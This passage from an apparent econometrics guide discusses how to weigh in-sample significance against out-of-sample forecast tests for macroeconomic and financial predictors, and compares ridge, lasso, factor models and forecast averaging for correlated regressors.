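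A more recent candidate is the output gap, the difference between actual and sustainable output. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) proposes a new estimate that forecast headline inflation better than all the alternative estimates between late 2015 and 2019. That period has only 17 quarters, and inflation was low and stable throughout. The comparison was also with other output gap estimates, so it does not show that using an output gap improves inflation forecasts.

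Survey forecasts have held up better than most regressions. Bargman and colleagues cite two large comparisons, from 2007 and 2013, in which surveys gave the best inflation forecasts. In the second, only judgmental forecasts, from private forecasters and Federal Reserve staff, reliably beat a forecast based on past inflation. Survey respondents can switch indicators when an old relation stops working, but a regression with fixed coefficients cannot. Averages of forecasts from many separate predictors were also far more stable than the individual forecasts in Stock and Watson's data.

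## Weighing significance against forecast results when they disagree

A reader who has both a t-statistic and a forecast comparison for a predictor faces one of four combinations of results. Welch and colleagues found examples of all four among predictors of the US equity premium:

| Predictor | t-statistic | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
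| Consumption growth late in the year | −3.40 | −6.02 | −4.48 | 4.9% |
| Combined valuation ratios of many shares | 3.44 | 1.08 | 0.48 | −2.2% |
| Average correlation between shares | 1.37 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 1.1% |
| Variance risk premium (option-implied minus actual variance) | 0.12 | 1.03 | −0.08 | −8.9% |

### What could explain each combination

If a predictor is significant and improves forecasts, the relation may be real and stable. But the forecast period is usually part of the sample used to compute the t-statistic, so a chance pattern in that period can produce both results.

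A search can also produce both results, although a raw gain in MSFE takes more attempts. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, simulated searches among useless regressors with 50 observations. In-sample, the chance that the best model passed a 5% test rose above 70% with 25 candidates. Out of sample, it took a search through 4,845 models with four regressors each to reach a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by the same margin, because estimation error worsens the larger model's forecasts. Tests such as Clark–West adjust for that error, which removes much of the protection against a search. This largely reconciles the result with Inoue and Kilian's view that a search undermines both in-sample and out-of-sample tests.

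When a significant predictor fails to improve forecasts, the size and timing of the losses help to identify the cause:

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Weak forecast test | A relative MSFE near or below 1, with a wide interval |
| Estimation error | A loss of 1–2% per coefficient, mostly in the early forecasts |
| Structural break | Large losses that begin at one date and continue |
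| Search | Losses that begin where the original study's data end |

Inoue and Kilian favour the first explanation, since in-sample tests usually have more power than out-of-sample tests. They also point out that a break cannot make a useless predictor significant, because a coefficient that was always zero never changed.

Goyal and Welch reply that if imprecise estimates were the problem, forecasts should start out poor and improve as the sample grows. The forecasts from their equity-premium models got worse instead. This is good evidence that low power isn't the main reason those models forecast poorly, but twenty or thirty quarterly forecasts are rarely enough to see such a pattern.

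An insignificant predictor that improves forecasts deserves more suspicion. Hansen and Timmermann consider good forecasts more likely to be spurious when the in-sample fit is poor. They cite Hansen's *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* (2010), which derives the joint distribution of in-sample and out-of-sample fit. Suppose, for example, that the forecaster estimates the coefficient once, on the first half of the sample, and the regressor varies equally in both halves. Using the predictor can then reduce the total squared forecast error over the second half by at most about (2/3)t² times the error variance, where t is the full-sample t-statistic. With t = 1 and 30 forecasts, the limit is 2.2% of the error variance per forecast. Updating the coefficients loosens the limit, but a 10% gain from such a predictor is still a reason to check for a weak benchmark, a convenient start date or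 a different sample.

A predictor that improves forecasts may also be insignificant for innocent reasons. A predictor with a true t-ratio of 1.5 helps forecasts but is insignificant in most samples, and a relation that began recently may not show in the full-sample coefficient because the earlier data weaken it. The average correlation between shares is an example of the second case, since nearly all of its effect is in the second half of the sample. Inoue and Kilian mention a third possibility, a coefficient that changes sign halfway through the sample, but they regard it as a curiosity because the two halves would have to cancel almost exactly.

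Goyal and Welch think it is unreasonable to propose a model that lacks in-sample significance, however well it forecasts. That rule seems too strict for a forecaster, who would have to discard many weak but useful predictors, though it is sensible for a journal.

A predictor that is neither significant nor helpful in forecasts may be useless, or the sample may be too short to tell. A wide confidence interval would suggest the sample is too short. A collinear predictor can also fail both tests because the equation already includes a close substitute.

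### Plotting the cumulative difference in squared errors

The most useful single check is a plot that Goyal and Welch drew for every predictor. It shows the running total of the benchmark's squared forecast error minus the model's. In the earlier three-quarter example, the differences were 1, 0 and 3, so the curve goes 1, 1, 4. The curve rises when the model forecasts better and falls when the benchmark does. Moving the zero line to the curve's height at a later date shows how the comparison would look if it started then.

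To trust a predictor, Goyal and Welch would want it to be significant in-sample and to forecast reasonably well over the whole period. They would also want its line to drift generally upwards, including in recent decades, and the rise not to come from one short or unusual episode.

Of the predictors that investors could have used at the time, only the share of equity in companies' new financing produced a significant forecast gain in Goyal and Welch's annual data. Its out-of-sample R² was 2.0% over the whole period but −15.3% over the last 30 years. In the 2004 version of the study, they traced the gain to three years, 1973–75, and found that the market fall of 1999–2002 had almost cancelled it. The ratio of book value to market value had an excellent record up to the 1973–75 oil shock and a poor one for the next quarter-century, so a single average would hide how much the performance of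 both predictors changed over time.

A line that falls gradually at first and then rises suggests estimation error. With an expanding window, including a predictor changes the expected squared error at quarter s by σ²(1/s − λ/T), where λ is the squared true t-ratio in the full sample of T quarters. If λ is 1.5 and T is 60, the line should fall until quarter 40 and then rise. Over 40 forecasts starting at quarter 21, it would end about 0.1 error variances below zero on average, even though the predictor is worth including by the end. But the end point has a standard deviation of about 2.9 error variances, so 60 quarters of data are too few to expect to see this shape.

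Rossi recommends a formal version, the fluctuation test. It computes a t-statistic for the difference in squared errors in each rolling window and compares the largest with a critical value that allows for the search over windows. One application used interest-rate differentials to forecast the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the whole sample, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of these forecasts was 0.0249, against 0.0245 for a forecast of no change, and the difference was not significant in ordinary tests. The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate forecasts were better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Rossi adds that such a temporary success may also be a fluke that researchers found by searching, which the plot alone can't rule out.

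### Subsamples, recessions, blocks and new data

Comparing coefficients across subsamples is a direct check for a break, but readers easily overinterpret the differences. An estimate from half the sample has a standard error √2 times the full-sample one, so the difference between the two halves has a standard error twice the full-sample one. For the credit spread in the opening table, the standard error of the difference is 0.80, so estimates of −0.5 and −1.2 would be compatible with a constant coefficient. Even if the true coefficient went from −1.6 to zero, a 5% test for a break at the known date would detect the change only about half the time.

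Re-estimating a regression without one recession shows how much the result depends on a few quarters. Comparing the coefficients is more informative than comparing the t-statistics, because recessions often supply much of a regressor's variation. If four recession quarters contain half the independent variation in the credit spread, leaving them out raises the standard error from 0.40 to 0.57. The t-statistic would then fall from −2.1 to −1.5 even if the coefficient stayed at −0.84. If the relation is stable, the change in the coefficient has a standard deviation of √(0.57² − 0.40²) = 0.40, so a move to −0.45, about one standard deviation, would be unremarkable. Such a result means that the evidence for the predictor comes largely from one event, but it doesn't discredit the predictor.

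Correlated regressors such as the credit spread and sentiment are best tested as a block in the forecast comparison as well as in the F-test.

Data that arrived after publication provide the only check here that the original researcher could not have influenced. Many of the return predictors that Goyal and colleagues re-tested failed it. The drawback is again low power. If the credit spread's true t-ratio were 2.1 in 60 quarters, it would be only 0.94 in 12 new ones. A one-sided 10% test would then detect the relation 37% of the time, or 58% of the time with 30 new quarters.

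### How far a failed forecast test should change the odds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate predictors are useful, and a 5% significance test has 60% power. We would expect significant results for 60 of the useful predictors and, by chance, 45 of the 900 useless ones. A significant result therefore raises the probability that a predictor is useful from 10% to 60/105, or 57%.

The forecaster then tests the significant predictors on new data, using a forecast test at the 10% level with 30% power. On average, 42 of the 60 useful predictors and 40.5 of the 45 useless ones fail, so a predictor that fails still has a 42/82.5, or 51%, probability of being useful. Failure is weak evidence against a predictor here because most useful predictors fail too. With 80% power, only 12 of the 60 useful predictors would fail, and the probability would drop to 12/52.5, or 23%.

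The same arithmetic covers all four combinations:

| Significance test | Later forecast test | Probability useful, if the forecast test has 30% power | Probability useful, if it has 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Passed | 80% | 91% |
| Significant | Failed | 51% | 23% |
| Not significant | Passed | 12% | 27% |
| Not significant | Failed | 4% | 1% |

With 20 to 40 quarterly forecasts, the power of a forecast accuracy test is probably closer to 30% than to 80%. A reader who drops a predictor because it failed such a test is mostly reacting to noise. The third row supports Hansen and Timmermann's suspicion of predictors that forecast well but are not significant, though this result depends heavily on assuming that only one candidate in ten is useful.

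The 57% is also an average over all significant results, including very large t-statistics. For a t-statistic of exactly 2.1 in absolute value, the probability that the predictor is useful is only about 33%. A useful predictor in this example has a true t-ratio of 2.2, which makes a value near 2.1 about 4.5 times as likely as for a useless predictor. If theory had predicted the sign beforehand and the estimate had that sign, the ratio would double and the probability would be 50%.

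### When both results come from the same sample

These calculations assume that the two tests are independent, given whether the predictor is useful. That assumption is reasonable when the forecasts are tested on new data, but wrong when the forecast period is part of the sample used to compute the t-statistic, as it is in most published comparisons.

In Goyal and Welch's simulations, forecast test results were correlated with in-sample results. They generated data in which the ratio of book value to market value was a real and stable predictor. A forecast test at the 5% level detected the relation in 42% of all samples, but in 67% of those where the in-sample test was also significant. Goyal and Welch argue that 67% is the relevant power, because nobody would run a forecast test on a predictor that was insignificant in sample.

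But useless predictors that happen to be significant also pass more often. Consider equal halves, with the coefficient estimated once on the first half and a 10% forecast test on the second. Among predictors that are significant at the 5% level in the full sample, these shares pass the forecast test:

| True relation | Share that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Constant, with a true t-ratio of 2.2 | 75% |
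| Ended halfway, with the same average coefficient | 8% |

If the relation is constant, passing the forecast test raises the probability that the predictor is useful only from 57% to about 60%, and failing lowers it to about 51%. Once the reader knows the exact t-statistic, the forecast result adds no information about whether the predictor is useful. The full-sample coefficient is the average of the two half-sample coefficients, and the forecast result depends on that average and on the difference between the two. With a constant relation, the difference is noise and has the same distribution whether or not the predictor is useful.

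The same forecast test is very informative about whether the relation lasted. Goyal and Welch rightly use it mainly for this purpose, as a diagnostic for an otherwise successful regression. Someone who treats a forecast failure on the same data as separate evidence about whether the coefficient was ever nonzero counts part of the evidence twice.

### Testing a theory, choosing a forecast or judging a policy claim

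Rossi notes that accuracy at the population coefficients matters to a researcher who wants to know which model describes the economy, while accuracy with estimated coefficients matters to a forecaster.

When the aim is to test a theory that credit conditions affect growth, the full-sample test should therefore get most of the weight, with the forecast comparison as a check on stability. The full-sample test should use corrected standard errors, adjust for specification search and, if the theory predicts a sign, use a one-sided alternative. Goyal and Welch concede that a researcher with complete confidence in the specification should rely on in-sample tests, but few macroeconomists have that confidence.

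A forecaster should care more about the expected gain and the recent record, and does not need either to be statistically significant. Selecting predictors by significance can still mislead, because it favors exaggerated estimates. In the Bayesian example, a significant predictor lowers the MSFE by an average of 4.1σ²/T if it is useful and raises it by 5.6σ²/T if it is useless. A forecaster who uses the estimated coefficient unadjusted therefore needs about a 58% probability that the predictor is useful to break even. The probability is 57% after a significant result, just below that threshold, and rises to 80% after a pass on new data. With 60 quarters, the expected gain at 80% is about 3.5% of the error variance.

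Someone judging a policy claim must also consider that the modeller may have an interest in the answer. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2011), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, analyse a policy-maker who relies on modellers who search for a good fit and misrepresent it. A Bayesian with honest modellers would use the whole sample, but this policy-maker can discourage the search by keeping a holdout sample that the modellers don't see. This is a stronger argument for holdout data than any based on statistical power, but it requires data the modellers really haven't seen, which for GDP usually means waiting for new figures.

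A predictor that forecasts held-out data well may still be a poor guide to policy. Rossi cites Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so a change of policy can alter the coefficients estimated under the old one. A claim about what would happen if a central bank narrowed credit spreads needs evidence from episodes in which spreads moved for reasons unrelated to the growth outlook.

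### A verdict on the credit spread

The opening table gives a coefficient of −0.84 on the credit spread, with a standard error of 0.40 and a p-value of 0.04. A full assessment needs several numbers missing from that table, so the rows marked "assumed" use invented but plausible values.

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collinearity | Correlation of −0.7 with sentiment | Joint p-value for the pair is 0.009 |
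| Autocorrelation (assumed) | 0.1 in the residuals, 0.8 in the spread's independent movement | Standard error 0.43, t = −1.94, p = 0.06 |
| Search (assumed) | The spread was the best of five separate candidates | p = 0.26 |
| Expected forecast gain | (t² − 2)/T with the corrected t-statistic | 2.9%, before allowing for search |
| Forecast comparison (assumed) | 30 forecasts, relative MSFE of 1.02 without retuning | 95% interval from an 18% loss to a 14% gain |
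| Cumulative plot (assumed) | Relative MSFE of 1.06 without four recession quarters | All of the gain came from the recession |
| Leaving out the recession (assumed) | Coefficient of −0.45, standard error 0.57 | Compatible with −0.84 and with zero |
| Pair in forecasts (assumed) | Relative MSFE of 0.93 when both variables are included | A gain, but within sampling error |

The same allowances for autocorrelation and search raise the joint p-value for the credit spread and sentiment from 0.009 to about 0.08. On the other hand, the estimate may be about 0.2 too close to zero if the credit spread reacts to news about growth as strongly as in the earlier example of Stambaugh bias.

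With those numbers, a defensible verdict would be:

In these 60 quarters, when the credit spread was one point wider, growth in the next quarter was about 0.8 points lower on average, holding current growth, the term spread and sentiment constant. The evidence that the spread matters by itself is weak, because the corrected 95% interval runs from −1.7 to just above zero, and the p-value is about 0.26 if the spread was chosen as the best of five candidates. Thirty forecasts are too few to tell whether the spread brings the small expected gain in accuracy, and it helped only in the one recession they covered. There is moderate evidence that the spread and sentiment together predict growth, so a forecaster could reasonably keep both, but their separate effects can't be estimated reliably from this sample. The regression does not show that narrowing credit spreads would raise growth.

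## Forecasting with correlated regressors without selecting by significance

A forecaster can use correlated regressors without first deciding which ones matter. The usual methods are ridge regression, the lasso, common factors and forecast averaging. Each reduces estimation error by restricting the coefficients, but works well only when its restriction is roughly true.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared residuals plus k times the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, so ridge regression suits an outcome that depends a little on many regressors. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, point out that a Bayesian would make the same forecast after assuming that the coefficients are normally distributed around zero.

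In the earlier example of two business surveys, the correlation is 0.95, there are 40 quarters, the error variance is 1 and both true coefficients are 0.5. Ridge multiplies the least squares estimates of the sum and the difference of the coefficients by different factors. With k = 2 these are

sum: T(1 + ρ)/[T(1 + ρ) + k] = 78/80 = 0.975

difference: T(1 − ρ)/[T(1 − ρ) + k] = 2/4 = 0.5

The precisely estimated sum of the coefficients hardly changes, while the imprecisely estimated difference between them halves. Each coefficient's standard error falls from 0.51 to 0.26, and its expected value falls by 2.5%, from 0.50 to 0.49.

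The gain in forecast accuracy is much smaller. Estimation error adds 0.050 to the MSFE under least squares, half of it from the sum and half from the difference. Under ridge it adds 0.031, of which 0.024 comes from the sum, 0.006 from the difference and 0.001 from the bias. Ridge lowers the MSFE by less than 2%, from 1.050 to 1.031, because most of a forecast error comes from shocks that no choice of coefficients can remove. Ridge helps more if the surveys stop moving together. If their correlation fell to zero after the sample ended, estimation error would add 0.14 to the MSFE under ridge and 0.51 under least squares.

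This example favours ridge because the true coefficients are equal, so shrinking their difference towards zero does no harm. The penalty is also a sensible size. With k above about 18, ridge would do worse than least squares even here. Forecasters usually choose k by trying several values on past data.

Ridge coefficients are poor evidence about individual regressors. If the true coefficients were 1 and 0, the ridge estimates would average 0.74 and 0.24, so a useless survey would appear to matter. The estimates' small standard errors don't reflect this bias.

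### The lasso

The lasso penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, and it works best when only a few regressors matter. If both surveys have positive estimated coefficients, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each, so their difference stays at its noisy least squares value until one coefficient reaches zero. With a penalty of 4 per unit, the lasso drops one of the two surveys in about a third of samples, and it is equally likely to drop either one.

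A zero coefficient therefore means that the regressor added too little to the fit, given the other regressors and the size of the penalty, not that it has no effect. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025), a review, recommends the elastic net for groups of highly correlated regressors. The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties, so it tends to keep or drop such regressors together.

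*Local Projections Inference with High-Dimensional Covariates without Exact Sparsity* (Cha, 2026) tests one coefficient using double selection, an alternative to the desparsified lasso. Double selection keeps every control that helps predict either the outcome or the regressor of interest.

### Common factors

A factor model replaces a large set of regressors with a few indices, usually principal components. The first component is the weighted average of the regressors that captures as much of their variance as possible, and each later component captures the most of what remains while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The forecaster regresses the outcome on the first few components. For the two surveys, the first component is their average, which accounts for 97.5% of their combined variance.

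The coefficient on a factor applies to the whole index. One can divide it among the individual regressors, but the shares depend on how the regressors move together and provide no evidence about which of them drives growth.

Factor forecasts assume that whatever moves most of the regressors also moves the outcome. Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak*, object that principal components are computed without using the outcome. For example, short and long interest rates move closely together, so their first principal component is roughly their average level. The gap between them, the term spread, ends up in a minor component that the forecaster may discard, even though it has sometimes predicted growth. Hounyo and Li first give more weight to series that predict the outcome and then select among them. With over 1,500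 monthly predictors and eight quarterly US targets, their method forecast more accurately than ordinary principal components at horizons from one quarter to two years. The predictors it selected changed sharply during the pandemic.

### Averaging forecasts from small models

A forecaster can also estimate a separate equation for each regressor and average the forecasts. As before, the coefficient in an equation with one survey is about 0.975, so averaging the two forecasts gives each survey a weight of about 0.49, almost the same as its weight under ridge. Each coefficient describes how growth moves with one survey when the other is left out of the equation, not the survey's effect with the other held fixed.

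Averaging relies on the regressors being correlated. If the surveys were uncorrelated, each equation would have a coefficient of 0.5, and the average would give each survey a weight of 0.25, half its true effect.

The next table compares the methods when the true coefficients add up to 1 but the total is split differently among them. The entries show how much estimation error and bias add to the MSFE, as a percentage of the error variance.

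| Method | True coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ridge, penalty of 2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Lasso, penalty of 4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| One factor (the average survey) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Average of two one-survey forecasts | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.9 |

The factor and the average forecast best when both surveys measure the same thing, and by far the worst when the difference between the surveys matters. Ridge never does much worse than least squares here, so it is a reasonable default for a forecaster who doesn't know how the effect is divided between the surveys.

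Giving better forecasts more weight in the average often fails to improve accuracy. Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1.0 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best weight on the first is 0.74, which lowers the MSFE by about 1.2% compared with equal weights. Estimating that weight from 40 past forecasts gives it a standard error of 0.34 and raises the MSFE by about 2.5%, so equal weights give a lower MSFE.

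Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, show that even without estimation error, equal weights are best exactly when every row of the covariance matrix of the forecast errors has the same sum. For two forecasts, this means equal error variances.

Stock and Watson averaged the forecasts from their one-predictor equations after removing the highest and lowest. They did this for seven countries, three horizons and two periods, with some gaps in the data. These are the results with all predictors included:

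| Outcome | Cases in which the average beat the autoregression | US relative MSFE four quarters ahead, 1971–84 | 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 41 of 42 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| GDP deflator | 35 of 39 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Real GDP | 32 of 39 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Industrial production | 42 of 42 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

In the one remaining case for consumer prices, the average tied with the autoregression. The record is impressive because few individual predictors beat the autoregression in both periods. But inflation rates in the seven countries rose and fell together, so the 41 successes provide much less evidence than 41 independent successes would.

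For US GDP after 1984, the average forecast was no better than the autoregression, but it avoided the large losses in accuracy from relying on the term spread alone. Averaging was less successful when every equation also contained the same second predictor, such as the term spread in the equations for output. Stock and Watson attribute this to the equations going wrong together, so that their errors no longer cancelled.

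### Recent comparisons on macroeconomic data

Boot and Keijsers compared ridge with principal components on monthly and quarterly US data, forecasting each series from its own lags and all the other series. They evaluated the forecasts from 1980 to 2023 and chose the ridge penalty and the number of factors using earlier forecast errors. With ten-year estimation windows and 102 series, principal components had the lower MSFE for 12.7% of series in monthly data (120 observations) and 19.6% in quarterly data (40 observations). Principal components did relatively better in the shorter samples, but even there ridge was more accurate for about four in five series. The comparison does not show whether either method forecasts better than an autoregression.

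Shrinkage matters more than the choice between these methods. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast next month's change in US unemployment with 130 predictors. They chose the penalty using forecasts for 1980–99 and tested it on forecasts from 2000 to 2024. For a linear model with a ridge penalty, the average absolute error of the median forecast was 7% below that of a constant forecast, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Without the penalty, the model's error was 13% above that of the constant forecast.

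The gain was larger for the 95th percentile, which measures the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. Compared with a constant, the loss was 28% lower with the penalty and 28% higher without it, though both figures have standard errors of about 13 points. Neural networks that allowed for nonlinear effects added little. But a constant is an easy benchmark to beat, and the forecasts used revised data.

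The gains over an autoregression are small. *MACROCAST* (2026) reports results for 123 monthly US series, using the data available at each date. One month ahead, the median relative MSFE was about 0.96 for a dynamic factor model and 0.98 for a Bayesian vector autoregression, which also shrinks its coefficients. Beyond three months, both did slightly worse than the autoregression. The best method, a model pretrained on many time series, reached 0.94 at one month and 0.99 at twelve.

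Combining forecasts has worked better for inflation in recent years. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* combines forecasts from individual prices, macroeconomic data and past inflation, with weights that can change over time. The combined forecasts were about as accurate as forecasts from past inflation alone before 2020, and more accurate at every horizon afterwards.

Feng and colleagues used 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019 to forecast US share returns. They compared equal weights, estimated weights, ridge, the lasso, the elastic net and principal components. At horizons of three and six months, no method dominated. At one month, equal weights and estimated weights both forecast worse than the historical mean, but a blend of the two had an out-of-sample R² of up to 5.4%. The gains shrank when they extended the data to 2024. The 5.4% is also the highest result from several ways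 of splitting the sample, so it is probably too optimistic.

Ridge can fail as well. *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) estimates flexible time-series models on short rolling windows. Ridge greatly improved the forecasts of real GDP, barely changed those of share returns and worsened those of unemployment, where the penalty shrank the coefficients too much and changed which model the selection criterion picked. In *LGB+*, kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear version of ridge, was the strongest machine-learning method for inflation after the pandemic, but its errors for unemployment one quarter ahead in the same period correspond to a relative MSFE of nearly 10.

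### The dispute over sparsity

A model is sparse if only a few of its coefficients differ from zero. The lasso relies on approximate sparsity, while ridge regression, factors and averaging suit a dense model, in which many regressors each matter a little.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) used a model in which each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution. They estimated both q and the amount of shrinkage from the data, so the data determined whether the model kept few predictors or many. They applied the model to six economic data sets, two each from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. A clear set of predictors emerged in only one, a microeconomic data set. In the other five, many different combinations of predictors fitted about equally well, and the paper called the apparent simplicity of lasso models an "illusion of sparsity".

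Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, tested this model on five of the six data sets. They added two columns of random numbers to each and recorded how often the model included them. It did so about 55% of the time in one macroeconomic data set, 71% and 48% of the time in a financial one, and 12% and 21% of the time in the other macroeconomic one. When they replaced the normal distribution with one that allows more large coefficients, only 7 of the 130 predictors in that second macroeconomic data set had an inclusion probability above one half.

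The criticism of the inclusion probabilities is fair. Including a useless regressor with a tiny coefficient fits about as well as leaving it out, so a probability near one half is little evidence of whether the regressor matters. But Fava and Lopes agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. Their results strengthen the case for caution, because the number of "relevant" predictors depended heavily on an assumption they could barely test with the data. The difference between a tiny coefficient and zero also hardly matters for forecasting.

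Forecast results don't settle the question either. According to Chi and colleagues, research from 2008 found that the lasso forecast about as well as ridge but that its choice of predictors was unstable. *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2019) found that setting small coefficients to zero often improved forecasts from models with 20 variables, but that sparse models tended to do worse in recessions.

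Whether a model is sparse also depends on how one writes it. The true coefficients on the two surveys are both 0.5, but in the earlier version, which uses the surveys' average and half the gap between them, the coefficients are 1 and 0. Rewriting the model this way changes lasso forecasts but not least squares forecasts. It also changes ridge forecasts if the forecaster standardizes the new variables. A penalty of 2 then shrinks the difference between the original coefficients by 5% instead of by half.

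Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much such choices matter in three published studies. One used the lasso to choose controls when estimating the effect of abortion on crime, with 576 observations and 294 possible controls. Some of the original controls were redundant, and the choice of which to drop did not affect the least squares estimate. But the lasso-based estimate for property crime ranged from −0.14 to −0.05 depending on that choice, a difference of nearly two standard errors. In a second study, which selected controls by their t-statistics, the estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on equally arbitrary choices of reference state and year.

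Their tests tended to reject sparsity in all three studies, and they recommend least squares unless the number of regressors is close to or exceeds the number of observations. Each study estimates one causal coefficient, so the recommendation does not carry over to forecasting, where ridge can beat least squares even with two regressors. The warning about arbitrary choices still applies, since the lasso may give a different forecast with two interest rates than with one of those rates and the spread between them.

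### What to report in place of stars

Regression tables usually mark significant coefficients with stars. For correlated regressors, an interval for the group is more useful. In the opening table, the credit spread and sentiment have coefficients of −0.84 and 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.40. They usually worsen together, so their combined effect matters. When the spread is one point wider and sentiment is one standard deviation lower, the estimated change in growth is −0.84 − 0.28 = −1.12 points.

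The F-statistic of 5.2 for the pair implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the two estimates. The standard error of the combined effect is therefore √(0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.16) = 0.36, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to −0.4. This is a clearer finding than either coefficient alone, although it still needs the corrections for autocorrelation and search. The researcher should choose the combination based on how the regressors normally move, not on which combination has the largest t-statistic.

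The forecast gain also needs an interval. In the earlier assessment, the pair had a relative MSFE of 0.93 over 30 forecasts. If the forecast errors with and without the pair have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the gain is √(0.39/30), or about 11 percentage points. The table would then show a gain of 7%, with an interval from a 15% loss to a 29% gain. It should also name the benchmark and the forecast dates.

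When a method selects variables, a table should show how often it selects each one. The researcher can estimate these frequencies by resampling blocks of quarters and repeating the whole selection each time. The frequencies depend on the method and the penalty, so the table should state both. For example, in *Forward Regression via Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization for Ultra-High Dimensional Linear Models* (2025), which forecasts the US federal funds rate one month ahead, the lasso kept about 42 variables on average and the adaptive lasso, a variant, kept about 27.

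Readers can easily mistake selection frequencies for probabilities that a variable matters. In the survey sample with estimates of 0.85 and 0.13, the method would select the first survey in about 95% of resamples and the second in about 60%, although their true coefficients are equal. The frequencies differ because the resamples are drawn from the original data, in which chance favoured the first survey. For near-copies like these, the table should also report how often the method selects at least one of them, which here is practically always.
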